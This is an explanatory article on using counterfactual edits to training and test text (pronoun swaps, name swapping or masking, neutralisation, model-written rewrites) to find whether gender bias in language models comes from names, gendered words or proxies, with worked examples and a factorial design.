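# Counterfactual data edits as tests of where gender bias in language models comes from

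## What are counterfactual data interventions, and what do they test?

A counterfactual data intervention is an edit to text that changes one property and leaves the rest alone, so that researchers can measure how that property affects a language model. Here the property is a cue to gender. An experimenter might change every "she" to "he", or replace every first name with a placeholder, then compare a model trained on the edited text with one trained on the original. Any difference between the two models beyond chance is an effect of the edit.

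Simple prompts can easily elicit gender bias from language models. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) tested 22 models on neutral prompts about occupations, and almost all over-produced "she" for jobs associated with women and "he" for jobs associated with men. For the jobs associated with women, GPT-3.5 Turbo, LLaMA 2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all since superseded, used "she" in over 45% of completions and "he" in under 4%. A first name can have a similar effect. In *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026), when a sentence about someone who had just received a degree used the name Lisa or Mary, the continuations tended towards caregiving, assisting and teaching, and "nurse" was among the likelier words.

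Neither result identifies the source. "Nurse" may have become linked to women because it appears near "she" or "Mary", or because of subtler signs in the text. The source matters when cleaning a training corpus, because if the association comes from first names, editing only the pronouns will not remove it.

### How a model learns the link

Language models learn associations from co-occurrence, the appearance of two words near each other or in the same document. The simplest case is a static word embedding, which gives each word a single vector (a list of perhaps 300 numbers) whatever sentence the word is in. GloVe, a widely used embedding method, begins with a table. As Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, describe it, the entry X_ij is a weighted count of how often word j turns up in the context of word i. Training then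 adjusts the vectors until, as nearly as possible,

w_i · u_j + b_i + c_j = log X_ij

Here w_i is the vector for word i, u_j is a second vector for word j in its role as context, and b_i and c_j are adjustable constants for the two words. The vector for "nurse" is therefore fitted to the "nurse" row of the table. Two words with similar rows get similar vectors, even if they never occur together.

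The other standard method, word2vec, learns by predicting words from their neighbours, but it comes to nearly the same thing. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, set out why: both methods learn only from pairwise co-occurrence, and the word2vec kind of embedding is in effect a compressed table of pointwise mutual information,

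PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

where P(i, j) is the probability that the two words share a stretch of text and P(i) P(j) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. If "nurse" appears beside "she" three times as often as chance predicts, the entry is log 3. If it appears exactly as often as chance predicts, the entry is zero.

Counting a few word pairs by hand is a poor substitute for a counterfactual data intervention. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) pointed out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", since writers tend not to mention a nurse's gender when it is the expected one. Counting these phrases would make nursing look like a male job. But the embedding they studied, word2vec trained on Google News, placed "nurse" closer to the female words because it drew on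 all the other contexts in which "nurse" appears.

Later models compute a new vector for a word in each context, so they can pick up word order and long-range patterns that a co-occurrence table discards. A masked language model such as BERT trains by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides, while a left-to-right model, the kind behind most chatbots, predicts each next word from what comes before. Training still pushes both to match how often words appear together. A model filling the blank in "the nurse said ___ was tired" lowers its error by giving "she" a probability close to its share of such sentences in the training text. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) compares the probabilities BERT gives "he" and "she" when 60 occupations are placed in 51 sentence frames. It repeats the comparison with "his" and "her", and with male and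 female first names.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyzes left-to-right training and concludes that concepts emerge as the main axes of variation in the training statistics. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that large models learn simple correlations between words before more complicated ones. Static embeddings are therefore a reasonable place to start, though a result found in them may not hold in a large model.

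### Three possible sources

Gendered words, whose meaning includes gender, such as "she", "father" or "actress", are an obvious possible source of gender bias in language models. *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (Bordia and Bowman, 2019) gives the example of "doctor", which co-occurs more often with male pronouns than with female ones.

First names could also convey gender stereotypes without any pronoun. The Google News embedding completes "John is to computer programmer as Mary is to" with "homemaker". Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for two lists of words, one gendered by definition ("waitress") and one gendered by stereotype ("sewing", "football"), and tested how well different word pairs sorted them into male and female. The pair Mary and John sorted 87% of the stereotype words correctly, almost as many as "she" and "he" (89%). The names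 sorted only 75% of the definitional words correctly, compared with 92% for the pronouns. In that embedding, names held about as much of the stereotype as pronouns did. These results don't show whether names acquired it independently of pronouns, since news text mixes the two in nearly every paragraph.

Proxies are cues that reveal gender without stating it, such as the name of a women's college. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,000 variants of 100 résumés, none with a name, which differed only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies they listed. Language models inferred the intended gender with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) between 0.911 and 0.980. This is evidence that models can infer gender from such cues. However, the researchers deliberately chose stereotyped markers, such as custom PCs for men and pastries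 for women, so the scores don't measure how much an ordinary résumé reveals.

The signal was weaker in real biographies. *Bias in Bios* (2019) deleted first names, pronouns and titles from them, but classifiers still identified the subject's gender 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of that accuracy came from gendered words that the deletion list had missed rather than from proxies, since "husband", "mother" and "woman" were among the most predictive words left.

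### When "nurse" and "she" never meet

The sources are hard to separate because they lean on one another. Take a corpus of four sentences:

- Mary is a nurse.
- Mary said she was late.
- John is an engineer.
- John said he was late.

"Nurse" and "she" never share a sentence, so their direct co-occurrence is zero. They can still be compared through the words that do share a sentence with each of them. These are {Mary, is, a} for "nurse", {Mary, said, was, late} for "she" and {John, said, was, late} for "he". "Nurse" and "she" have one word in common, Mary, so their cosine similarity (the usual measure of closeness between vectors, 1 for identical direction and 0 for nothing in common) is 1/(√3 × √4), or about 0.29. "Nurse" and "he" have no words in common, so their similarity is 0, and the name Mary alone makes "nurse" closer to "she" than to "he".

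Swapping the pronouns only in corpus sentences that mention a nurse changes nothing, because those sentences have no pronouns. Swapping every pronoun in the corpus makes "nurse" similar to "he" instead of "she", but its similarity to "Mary" does not change. Replacing both names with the same placeholder leaves "nurse" equally close to "she" and "he", at 0.29 each. The same bias can therefore appear unchanged, reversed or removed, depending on which words the experimenter edits and which words the bias score uses.

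When two words are linked through a third, linguists call it second-order co-occurrence. Lemaire and Denhière (2008), in *Effects of High-Order Co-occurrences on Word Semantic Similarity*, found 131 uses of "internet" and 94 of "web" in 24 million words of the newspaper *Le Monde*, but no paragraph with both, although the two are plainly associated. They then fed French children's texts, paragraph by paragraph, into an early embedding method and recorded how much each paragraph changed the similarity of chosen word pairs. In that model, indirect links also raised similarity, but much less than direct ones. For "buy" and "shop", paragraphs with both words added 0.73 to the similarity, while paragraphs with neither word, but with words that co-occur with both, added 0.11.

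They can matter more when the target is gender bias. Brunet and colleagues estimated how much each article in 20 years of the *New York Times* contributed to the link between men and science in a GloVe embedding. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the bias test's science or arts words, only synonyms for them alongside some of the test's male or female terms.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect an association to survive the removal of its most visible examples. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain an earlier finding that the analogy between king–queen and man–woman persists even when experimenters delete such masculine–feminine pairs from the corpus. In their model, a word has attributes, such as feminine or royal, and each attribute affects how often the word co-occurs with every other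 word in the vocabulary, so the gender axis depends on a large number of word pairs. Karkada and colleagues found a similar result outside gender: the twelve months still formed a circle in an embedding trained without any sentence in which two months appear together. By analogy, editing the pronouns might leave much of the gender axis in place, but finding out how much would require an experiment on gender.

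Names also complicate the editing. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) criticised a rule that left gendered words unchanged when they referred to a named person. Under that rule, a passage about Tom, a powerful executive, keeps "he" beside "executive". Because the method trained on both the original text and an edited copy, that pairing appeared twice in the training data.

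### The definition, and the two kinds of edit

Four ingredients define an intervention on training text. D is the original corpus, T is the edit, A is the training procedure that turns a corpus into a model, and M is a score for the bias of that model. Then

effect = M(A(T(D))) − M(A(D))

If the ordinary model scores 26 and the model trained on edited text scores 10, the effect is −16. A negative effect means the edit reduced the bias. Brunet and colleagues, who defined a document's contribution by deleting it, subtract in the opposite order, so a positive number in their work means the document had been adding bias.

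Only the training text should differ between the runs being compared, but training also involves randomness, so two runs on identical text give different scores. In the *New York Times* embeddings, the baseline bias score averaged 1.14 with a standard deviation of 0.124 between runs, and the effect of deleting one typical article was too small to distinguish from that variation. An effect is credible only when it is large relative to the variation between repeated runs.

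Training a large language model from scratch for each edit would be very expensive. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, instead start from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. They edit the next stretch of training text, resume training on it, and compare the result with a run on the unedited text. In the formula, D is then that stretch of text and A is the resumed training run. When they swapped pronouns in documents mentioning stereotyped occupations, the gender gap shrank in two sizes of OLMo 2, a model with public training data. They take a measurable change to show that the edited property is a cause of the behaviour, even if it is not the only cause and the behaviour does not disappear.

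Edits to test text do not change the model. The experimenter gives a trained model two versions of the same input and compares the outputs. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to estimate a salary from 2,484 résumés, keeping work history, education and skills word for word the same across versions. The male version got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and recruiter role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The versions differed in name, honorific, pronouns and descriptive adjectives all at once, so the overall gap cannot be attributed to any one of them. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests names and pronouns separately, using male and female names in one experiment and gender-neutral names followed by "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)" in another.

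A test-side edit tests less than it seems to. *Bias in Bios*, which also includes a swap of this kind, distinguishes two questions: which occupation a classifier would predict if a biography had used the other gender's pronouns, and which it would predict if the person had been of the other gender. The swap answers only the first, because a person of the other gender might have written a different biography.

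A test-side edit also cannot show what training text a model learned a bias from. Suppose a model estimates a lower salary for Mary than for John. It may have learned this from text about women called Mary, or it may have learned it from sentences with "she" and learned separately that Mary is usually "she". The test would show the same gap in both cases, and only a change to the training text can distinguish them. Training-side edits can show that pronouns contributed to a bias, but not which cue in a prompt triggers it.

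### Direct and indirect bias

The score M needs a definition of bias, and Bolukbasi and colleagues supplied the two that later work on embeddings took up. Direct bias is an association between a stereotyped word (one with no gender in its meaning, such as "nurse") and explicitly gendered words. To measure it they took the differences between ten pairs of vectors, such as "she" minus "he", and extracted the single direction g that best summarised them. Direct bias is then the average, over a set N of words that ought to be neutral, of how far each word leans along g:

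DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

The exponent c controls how strictly the measure counts small leanings. With c = 1 and 327 occupations, the Google News embedding scored 0.08. One of the ten pairs was Mary and John, so even this early measure mixed names with gendered words.

Indirect bias is an association between two stereotyped words that comes from their shared link to one gender. In the same embedding "receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", and little about reception work explains that. To put a number on it, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed from both vectors the part that lies along g, rescaled what was left, and calculated the fraction of the original similarity that had gone:

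β(w, v) = [ w·v − (w⊥·v⊥) / (‖w⊥‖ ‖v⊥‖) ] / (w·v)

where w⊥ and v⊥ are the vectors without their gender part. For "receptionist" and "softball" the fraction was 67%. For "pitcher" and "softball", which belong together for ordinary reasons, it was −1%.

"Direct bias" and "indirect bias" describe where a bias shows up in the finished model, not how it got there. In the four-sentence corpus, the association between "nurse" and "she" counts as direct bias, even though the two words are connected only through Mary. Indirect bias is harder to edit away. Bolukbasi and colleagues observed that "receptionist" would still be closer to "softball" than to "football" even if every gendered word were deleted from the embedding.

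### WinoBias

Bias has to be measured differently in language models that compute a new vector for every context, and several experiments on these models use WinoBias. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) built it in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* to test coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. It has 3,160 sentences, each with one pronoun and two people identified only by their occupations. US labour statistics give the share of women in each of the 40 occupations, from 2% for carpenters to 95% for secretaries. Every sentence has a version with a male pronoun and one with a female pronoun.

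In one type of sentence, working out whom the pronoun refers to requires knowledge of the world. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", "she" most sensibly refers to the developer, since the designer presumably did like the design. Developers are mostly men, so this version is anti-stereotypical, and the version with "he" is stereotypical. In the other type, which follows a pattern like "The secretary called the mechanic and then thanked him for the repair", grammar is enough to identify the person. The pronoun's gender doesn't help identify the right person in either type.

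The score is the gap in accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions, and a system passes if it does equally well on both, for both types of sentence. The best neural system of 2018 had an F1 score of 76.0 out of 100 on stereotypical sentences of the first type and 49.4 on anti-stereotypical ones. The gap averaged 21.1 points across the three systems in the study. To test a general language model, Nadkarni and colleagues add a question asking which occupation the pronoun refers to, and take the occupation to which the model assigns the higher probability as its answer.

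A large accuracy gap on WinoBias is good evidence of bias, but a small gap is weak evidence of fairness. Zhao and colleagues warned that a system can pass the test and still be biased. A model that guessed at random would have no gap, so accuracy should be reported alongside it. WinoBias also identifies people by occupation and pronoun but not by first name, so a model trained on pronoun-swapped text could pass and still finish a sentence about Mary with "nurse".

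## How is text edited so that one gender cue changes and the rest stays?

The obvious way to edit a gender cue is to search for certain words and replace them. But English spreads a person's gender over several words that have to agree with each other. This passage has a name, an occupation and four pronouns:

> Amy is a nurse. Her patients trust her, and she taught herself Spanish.

To isolate the effect of pronouns, an experimenter would change all four pronouns to male ones and keep the name "Amy". Amy's patients would then trust "him", which few people would write. Changing the name as well makes the passage natural again, but then any effect could come from the name or the pronouns. Most of the methods below give up some naturalness or some ability to separate the cues.

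### Swapping gendered words

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, compiled a list of gendered word pairs, such as he–she, father–mother and actor–actress. Their simplest edit, the "naive intervention", replaces every listed word with its partner.

"Her" has no single partner. It corresponds to "his" in "her patients" but to "him" in "trust her", so a program that always chose "his" would write "His patients trust his". Lu and colleagues used part-of-speech tags, which label each word's grammatical role, to tell the two uses apart. With the tags, the passage becomes:

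> Amy is a nurse. His patients trust him, and he taught herself Spanish.

"Herself" stays unchanged because the list has no entry for it. In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) found the same gap in the larger dictionary that Hall Maudslay and colleagues built on this list. In a sentence about Laura, who taught herself Python, the dictionary changed "Laura" to "Anthony" but left "herself" as it was.

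Some pairs should not be on the list, such as "manager" and "manageress", "poet" and "poetess", and "governor" and "matron". Hall Maudslay and colleagues object that "manager" has become gender-neutral, and that the swap perpetuates a male reading of it. In a study of occupations, such swaps are worse than awkward because they change the words whose link to gender the study is trying to measure. Other entries cause errors because they have a second meaning. When Tokpo and Calders ran a biography through the dictionary, a woman's bachelor's and master's degrees became "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy".

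A stricter word list avoids some of these errors. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) require each entry to be an unambiguous label for a group. They exclude personal names, professions and other words with stereotyped associations. Of the 222 pairs in a widely used list, 171 met these criteria. They also had GPT-4.1 generate more than 1,100 words for each gender, then reviewed the 324 most frequent pairs by hand and kept 142. They removed "manager" as ambiguous and "manageress" as archaic.

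No list can pair every word, since "uterus" and "breastfeed" have no male counterpart. Some sentences make sense for only one gender. *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover* (Thakur, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a woman who needs to see a gynaecologist.

### Sparing named people

Swapping every gendered word turns "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth". To prevent this, Lu and colleagues' second version, the "grammar intervention", keeps a gendered word if it refers to the same person as a proper noun. All four pronouns in the passage refer to Amy, so this version leaves the passage unchanged.

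The rule matters because of how Lu and colleagues used the edited text. In counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), the model trains on the original corpus together with an edited copy:

D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}

Here c is the edit, x is a text and y is its label, if the task has labels. The edit does not change the label. If "nurse" appears with "she" 90 times and with "he" 10 times in the original corpus, the edited copy reverses these counts, and the combined corpus has 100 of each. But a passage that the rule leaves unedited has the same pronouns in both halves, so it does not help balance the counts.

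The rule could strengthen a bias, as Hall Maudslay and colleagues object, but only in some corpora. A pairing that the rule leaves unedited appears twice as often, but the corpus is also twice as long, so the outcome depends on the sentences that the rule does edit.

Suppose a corpus has 90 sentences about named executives, 80 with "he" and 10 with "she", and another 30 about unnamed executives. The edited copy repeats the 90 unchanged and swaps the pronouns in the 30, so the original and the copy together have 30 sentences with "he" and 30 with "she" about unnamed executives. Across all the sentences, "he" outnumbers "she" 190 to 50, or 3.8 to 1. If the unnamed executives were originally 20 men and 10 women, the ratio started at 100 to 20, or 5 to 1, and the edit reduced the bias. If they were 10 men and 20 women, it started at 90 to 30, or 3 to 1, and the edit made the bias worse. The objection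 is right when unnamed people had been offsetting the stereotype. Otherwise, the rule preserves much of the bias without adding to it.

When Lu and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, swapping every listed word cut their occupation-bias score by 85%, while an edit that spared named people cut it by only 46%. The comparison somewhat favours the simpler edit, because the bias test used the same swap. The ungrammatical sentences did no visible harm to the model, which predicted ordinary text about equally well after either edit.

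### Swapping half of the documents

Adding an edited copy of a corpus to the original also distorts its word counts. Every word that the edit leaves alone appears exactly twice as often, so nearly all counts are even and almost no word appears only once, whereas many words in natural text do. Natural text also keeps gaining new words as it gets longer, a pattern known as Heaps' law, but the copy doubles the length and adds hardly any.

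Doubling the corpus can also change which words get a vector. Hall Maudslay and colleagues discarded words with fewer than ten occurrences before training their embeddings, so a word that appeared five times in the original corpus would get a vector only after doubling.

Their alternative, counterfactual data substitution (CDS), edits documents without adding copies. The program either swaps all the listed words in a document or leaves it unchanged, each with probability 0.5. The Amy passage therefore appears once, in either its original or its swapped form. Hall Maudslay and colleagues admitted that the effect of duplication on an embedding was hard to predict, and Tokpo and Calders later noted that nobody had shown duplication to be harmful. CDS is still faster, because it keeps the corpus at its original size.

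The program applies one decision to each whole document so that a person does not change gender partway through. Görge and colleagues edit sentence by sentence instead. Their basic method replaces male words with female ones in half of the relevant sentences, so a long article about one man can alternate between "he" and "she".

CDS balances a corpus only on average. If a rare occupation appears in ten documents, all about women, the edit has about a one in four chance of splitting them exactly five to five, and about a one in nine chance of a split of eight to two or worse. For common words such as "nurse", the imbalance should be small.

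### Swapping names

The Names Intervention of Hall Maudslay and colleagues swaps first names along with the other gendered words, so it needs no exception for named people. In their dictionary Amy's partner is Frank:

> Frank is a nurse. His patients trust him, and he taught herself Spanish.

The pairs come from US Social Security records, which list the first names of people born since 1880 with the number of men and women who had each name. Hall Maudslay and colleagues took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender and gave each name two coordinates: its count for its main gender and its count for the other gender. They then looked for the one-to-one pairing σ that minimises the total distance

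Σ ‖p_i − q_σ(i)‖

where p_i is the point for male name i and q_σ(i) is the point for its female partner. This is a bipartite matching problem, which means pairing the members of two groups at the lowest total cost, and a standard algorithm called the Hungarian method solves it exactly.

In an invented example, four names have these counts, in thousands: John (100, 1), Jordan (40, 20), Mary (95, 1) and Taylor (45, 25). Pairing John with Mary and Jordan with Taylor gives a total distance of 5 + 7.1 = 12.1. Pairing John with Taylor and Jordan with Mary gives 60.0 + 58.2 = 118.2, so the algorithm chooses the first pairing.

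Pairing names by frequency alone could match John with Taylor, a name both men and women use. If a Taylor in the text was a man, the swap would rename him John but change his pronouns to female ones.

Matching names only by how strongly gendered they are could pair James with Sybil, although James is far more common. Suppose the corpus mentions James 10,000 times and Sybil 10 times. After counterfactual data substitution (CDS), about 5,000 mentions of Sybil come from documents written about a James, and about five from documents written about a Sybil. Sybil then appears mostly in masculine contexts, so the bias has moved to that name instead of disappearing.

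Names that are also common words cause another kind of error. A program should change the name "Rose" but not the word for the flower, so Hall Maudslay and colleagues used named-entity recognition, software that finds the names of people, places and organisations in a text. The software makes mistakes. In one biography that Tokpo and Calders processed, "he" became "she" but the name "Mark" did not change.

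Names that are also ordinary words can also distort a measurement. Thakur and colleagues ranked gendered pairs by how differently BERT treated the two words, and the pair "Will" and "May" came second, almost level with "he" and "she". The version of BERT they used ignores capital letters, so the score may largely reflect the verbs "will" and "may".

Even a correct swap can change more than gender. The matching doesn't control for age, ethnicity or class, all of which a first name can suggest. Amy was most popular in the United States in the 1970s and Frank in the early twentieth century, so the edited nurse may also seem older. Averaging over many pairs reduces this problem only if the differences partly cancel out.

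### Masking names

A mask removes the name's gender without supplying another. Zhao and colleagues, who built WinoBias, replaced each named entity with a numbered placeholder and used the same placeholder throughout a document. "Barack Obama" became "E1 E2", and a later "Obama" became "E2". The Amy passage becomes:

> E1 is a nurse. Her patients trust her, and she taught herself Spanish.

Numbering the placeholders consistently lets a coreference resolution system still tell people apart. Replacing names with placeholders also keeps a swapped pronoun from clashing with the gender of a name, so "John went to his house" becomes "E1 went to her house". To build their swapping rules, Zhao and colleagues asked five crowd workers to rewrite each gendered phrase for the other gender, then extracted the word changes from the answers.

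The placeholders may carry a faint gender cue. If the first person named in a news article is usually a man, "E1" will occur more often near male words than "E4" does. Shuffling the numbers within each document would remove that cue.

Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, replaced every name with the same token. In a passage about Amy and her brother Tom, both names would become the same word. That would ruin a coreference task, but it matters less for a static embedding, which does not track individuals.

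It is less clear how much their mask removed. They built a list of gendered names that occur more than 10,000 times in the Social Security records, but they also wrote that the edit replaced all named entities. Named-entity software usually marks places and organisations as well as people. If the mask covered these too, it also removed proxies for gender such as the names of women's colleges, and the measured effect would not come from first names alone.

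Masking limits what the experiment can measure. An embedding trained on fully masked text has no vector for "Amy", so the experiment cannot test whether "Amy" is still close to "nurse". Tokpo and Calders also point out that a model trained on masked text may have to process real names once it is in use.

### Neutralising gendered words

Yarrabelly and colleagues also made the opposite edit, which removes the gendered words and keeps the names. They joined the two words of each pair into one token and used it wherever either word had appeared:

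> Amy is a nurse. Hisher patients trust himher, and heshe taught himselfherself Spanish.

Merging the pronouns this way assumes that the list includes the reflexive pronouns and that the program resolves "her" correctly. The text looks strange, but an embedding starts with no information about how words are spelled, and the merged token keeps the pronoun's place in the sentence. "He" and "she" no longer have separate vectors, so researchers have to measure bias another way, such as by checking whether stereotyped occupations still form male and female clusters.

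A pretrained model already knows English, so it needs replacements that it can read. Thakur and colleagues tried three:

- **"Person" for every gendered word.** The passage becomes "Amy is a nurse. Person patients trust person, and person taught person Spanish." The gender has gone from the pronouns, and so has most of the grammar.
- **A neutral word for each gendered word.** "He" becomes "they" and "schoolgirl" becomes "schoolkid". Their example for "her" is "their", which would give "Their patients trust their" if the program applied it everywhere.
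- **A phrase with both genders.** "She" can become "she and he", and "boy" can become "either girl or boy", in random order. "She and he taught" now describes two people.

Thakur and colleagues said this "blunt substitution" made the model worse at choosing meaningful words, and they advised against applying the phrases to a whole dataset.

"They" reads better but brings an ambiguity of its own:

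> Amy is a nurse. Their patients trust them, and they taught themself Spanish.

Until they reach "themself", readers could think that the patients were the ones teaching. *They* is also usually plural in training text. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) therefore describes a swap that applies only when the program finds a clearly singular antecedent, the earlier word the pronoun refers to. "Amy" meets that condition, although the sentence remains ambiguous. Verbs may also have to change, as when "she is" becomes "they are". In *They, Them, Theirs*, Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021) trained a model to do such rewriting without human-labelled data, and it got fewer than 1% of the words wrong.

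Nouns are harder to neutralise than pronouns. The replacement list in *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'* (2024) has sensible entries, such as "bartender" for "barman", and awkward ones, such as "baseperson" for "baseman". Some replacements change more than gender. For example, "almsman", a person who lives on charity, becomes "medical social worker", which adds an occupation.

### Edits written by models

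Word lists fail because they ignore context. Models can use it, but training one to make these edits requires pairs of original and correctly edited sentences, which are scarce. Tokpo and Calders produced them automatically in four steps:

1. Swap the words and names with the dictionary of Hall Maudslay and colleagues.
2. Use ELECTRA, a model trained to detect replaced words, to find words that look wrong in their context, and mask them.
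3. Use BART, a model trained to repair damaged text, to fill the gaps.
4. Use a BERT classifier to discard any text whose apparent gender has not changed.

In the Amy passage, the first step produces "he taught herself". The second should mask "herself", and the third should fill in "himself". Tokpo and Calders then trained another BART model to produce the edited text directly from the original. Its training loss was the sum of two penalties, one for departing from the repaired text and one for failing to change the gender.

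This model corrected many of the dictionary's errors. For example, it changed the name Mark, which the dictionary had missed, to Helen. It also made unrequested changes. In one real biography, Amy, who had a Bachelor of Nursing, became Frank. The dictionary gave him a "Spinster of Nursing", and the model gave him a Master of Nursing. The model's error is harder to notice and worse for an experiment, because the man now has a higher degree than the woman he replaced.

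*FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) also automates the word list. The user supplies one pair, such as "she" and "he", and a classifier trained on BERT's vectors for those two words picks out other gendered words in a corpus. A second network converts each word's vector into a form in which a few coordinates hold the gender. It replaces those coordinates with the average for the other gender and converts the result back to find the partner word. The partner can vary with the word's context, so the program keeps the most frequent one. The program then repairs the swapped text and trains a rewriter on it, much as in the earlier method.

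The automatic list has good pairs, such as "nephew" and "niece", but it also changes "human" to "female" and "Jesus" to "Mary". It changes Henry, Richard and Thomas all to Elizabeth, which would distort name counts. Tokpo and Calders added the Names Intervention to handle names.

They also compared several editors on a biography of a beauty-contest winner whose name is spelled both Christina and Kristina. The dictionary replaced the two spellings with different male names, Joe and Gilbert, and left "Miss Earth" unchanged. ChatGPT used "Christian" both times and wrote "Mr. Earth". The small 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 changed the contest to "Mister Hero". FairFlow got the title right but replaced one of the names with "he". ChatGPT was generally good at these edits but sometimes skipped names, especially those of public figures. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes, but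 the experimenter still has to choose whether to rename public figures, since keeping the name keeps the text true but leaves a gender cue in place.

Later methods give language models narrower tasks. Görge and colleagues first exclude sentences that appear political or historical, because swapping gender in them would create false statements. A language model then chooses the replacement word in 80% of cases, and the rest are chosen at random from the list. A language model also checks the finished sentence for grammar and factual errors. A human reviewer judged 77 of 100 decisions correct, compared with 40 for plain swapping. Correct decisions could include leaving a sentence unchanged, and this method changed only 80,000 sentences, compared with 190,000 for plain swapping, so the gain came partly from attempting fewer edits. The excluded sentences also keep their original gender, so if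 history and politics are mostly about men, much of the imbalance remains.

Some words and phrases combine two properties, so even a good prompt has to specify which one to change. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses the example "a gay man", which states both orientation and gender. Its prompt tells the model to change only the relevant part, giving "a gay woman" if the edit is to gender or "a straight man" if it is to orientation. Studies of occupations face a similar problem with "waitress". Replacing it with "waiter" changes the gender and keeps the job, while masking the whole word removes both.

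Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, deliberately change more of the text than an ordinary swap does. After the swap, they use Llama-3-8B to rephrase each sentence with added context so that the training text looks more natural. They then discard the 30% of rewrites with the highest semantic entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about a text's meaning. To estimate it, they sample several rephrasings, group those that mean the same thing, and measure how the probability spreads over the groups.

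Having a language model swap the gender cue and add context may be a good way to reduce bias without damaging the trained model's English, which is what it was designed to do, but it is a poor way to find out where the bias came from. If asked for more context about a nurse, the rewriting model could add a uniform, a family or a night shift, and bring in its own stereotypes. To isolate the effect of the swap, an experimenter would also have to train on text that the same rewriting model had rephrased without changing the gender cue.

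### Checking for leftover cues

The errors differ from method to method, so the checks should too.

| Edit | Typical errors | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping gendered words | "Herself" left behind; "Spinster of Nursing" | Search for gendered words missing from the list, and read the most frequent replacements in context |
| Sparing named people | Whole passages unchanged | Count the gendered words that the rule left alone |
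| CDS | Rare occupations unbalanced by chance | Count male and female documents for each occupation |
| Swapping names | Mark left as Mark; one woman turned into two men | Compare names and pronouns within each document |
| Masking names | Names missed; places and organisations removed | Search for known first names, and list what the mask replaced |
| Neutralising | Broken grammar; "they" read as plural; changed meanings | Search for remaining gendered words, and read a sample |
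| Rewriting by a model | New facts; skipped names; corrected spelling | Compare each text with the original word by word |

Automatic scores can miss the most important errors in these edits. *MUtE* (2026), a method that edits a text's vector and decodes it back into words, uses a gender substitution rate, which is the share of pronouns and titles in the output that match the intended gender. If the intended gender is male, "Frank is a nurse. His patients trust him, and he taught herself Spanish" scores 75%, because three of its four pronouns match. If all four pronouns were male but the name were still "Amy", the passage would score 100%. That score is right for an edit meant to change only pronouns, but it would hide the failure of an edit meant to change names too.

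A classifier can also miss names that an edit failed to change. Tokpo and Calders trained BERT to identify the gender of a biography's subject and counted how often an edit flipped its prediction. The rate was 98.7% when the dictionary edits included name swaps and 98.4% when they didn't. The other words were evidently almost enough for the classifier to identify gender, so a high flip rate is little evidence that the names have changed.

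The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower means more fluent. On a set of online comments, the originals scored 100.8 and the model-written edits 92.8. Tokpo and Calders attribute the originals' high score partly to typing and grammar mistakes. An edit that scores better than its original has probably corrected some of those mistakes, and so has changed more than gender. An edit used in an experiment should have a perplexity close to the original's and few changed words.

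Word counts can show whether a whole corpus is still unbalanced after editing. Görge and colleagues use a score that, for two genders, equals the distance between the male share of gendered words and one half. In a 50-million-token corpus, the score was 0.216, meaning 71.6% of the gendered words were male. Switching to neutral nouns and singular "they" removed many gendered words of both kinds, but 64.5% of those that remained were male, a score of 0.145. The score counts only listed words, so it cannot detect names or proxies.

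A broader check for masked or neutralised text, used in *Bias in Bios*, is to train a classifier to recover the original gender from the edited version. The classifier has to learn from edited text, because one trained on ordinary text may rely on the pronouns that the edit removed and never learn the subtler signs. If it beats chance, its most predictive words help to identify the cause. A gendered noun suggests a gap in the word list, "Amy" suggests that the name mask failed, and the name of a women's college suggests a proxy that neither edit was designed to remove.

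## What comparison would show whether names or gendered words are responsible?

If an experimenter masks every first name in a corpus, retrains the model and finds almost the same bias as before, names may still have contributed to that bias. The masked text keeps all its pronouns, and if "she" links "nurse" to women as strongly as "Mary" did, the pronouns alone could sustain the bias. An experiment that neutralises the gendered words and keeps the names has the same weakness.

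The remedy is a factorial design, which tests every combination of the edits. Two edits give four versions of the corpus:

| | Names kept | Names masked |
|---|---|---|
| **Gendered words kept** | Original text | Names masked |
| **Gendered words neutralised** | Words neutralised | Both edits |

The experimenter trains a model on each version of the corpus by the same procedure and gives all four models the same bias test. That test cannot use the vectors for "she" or "Amy", since some versions no longer contain those words.

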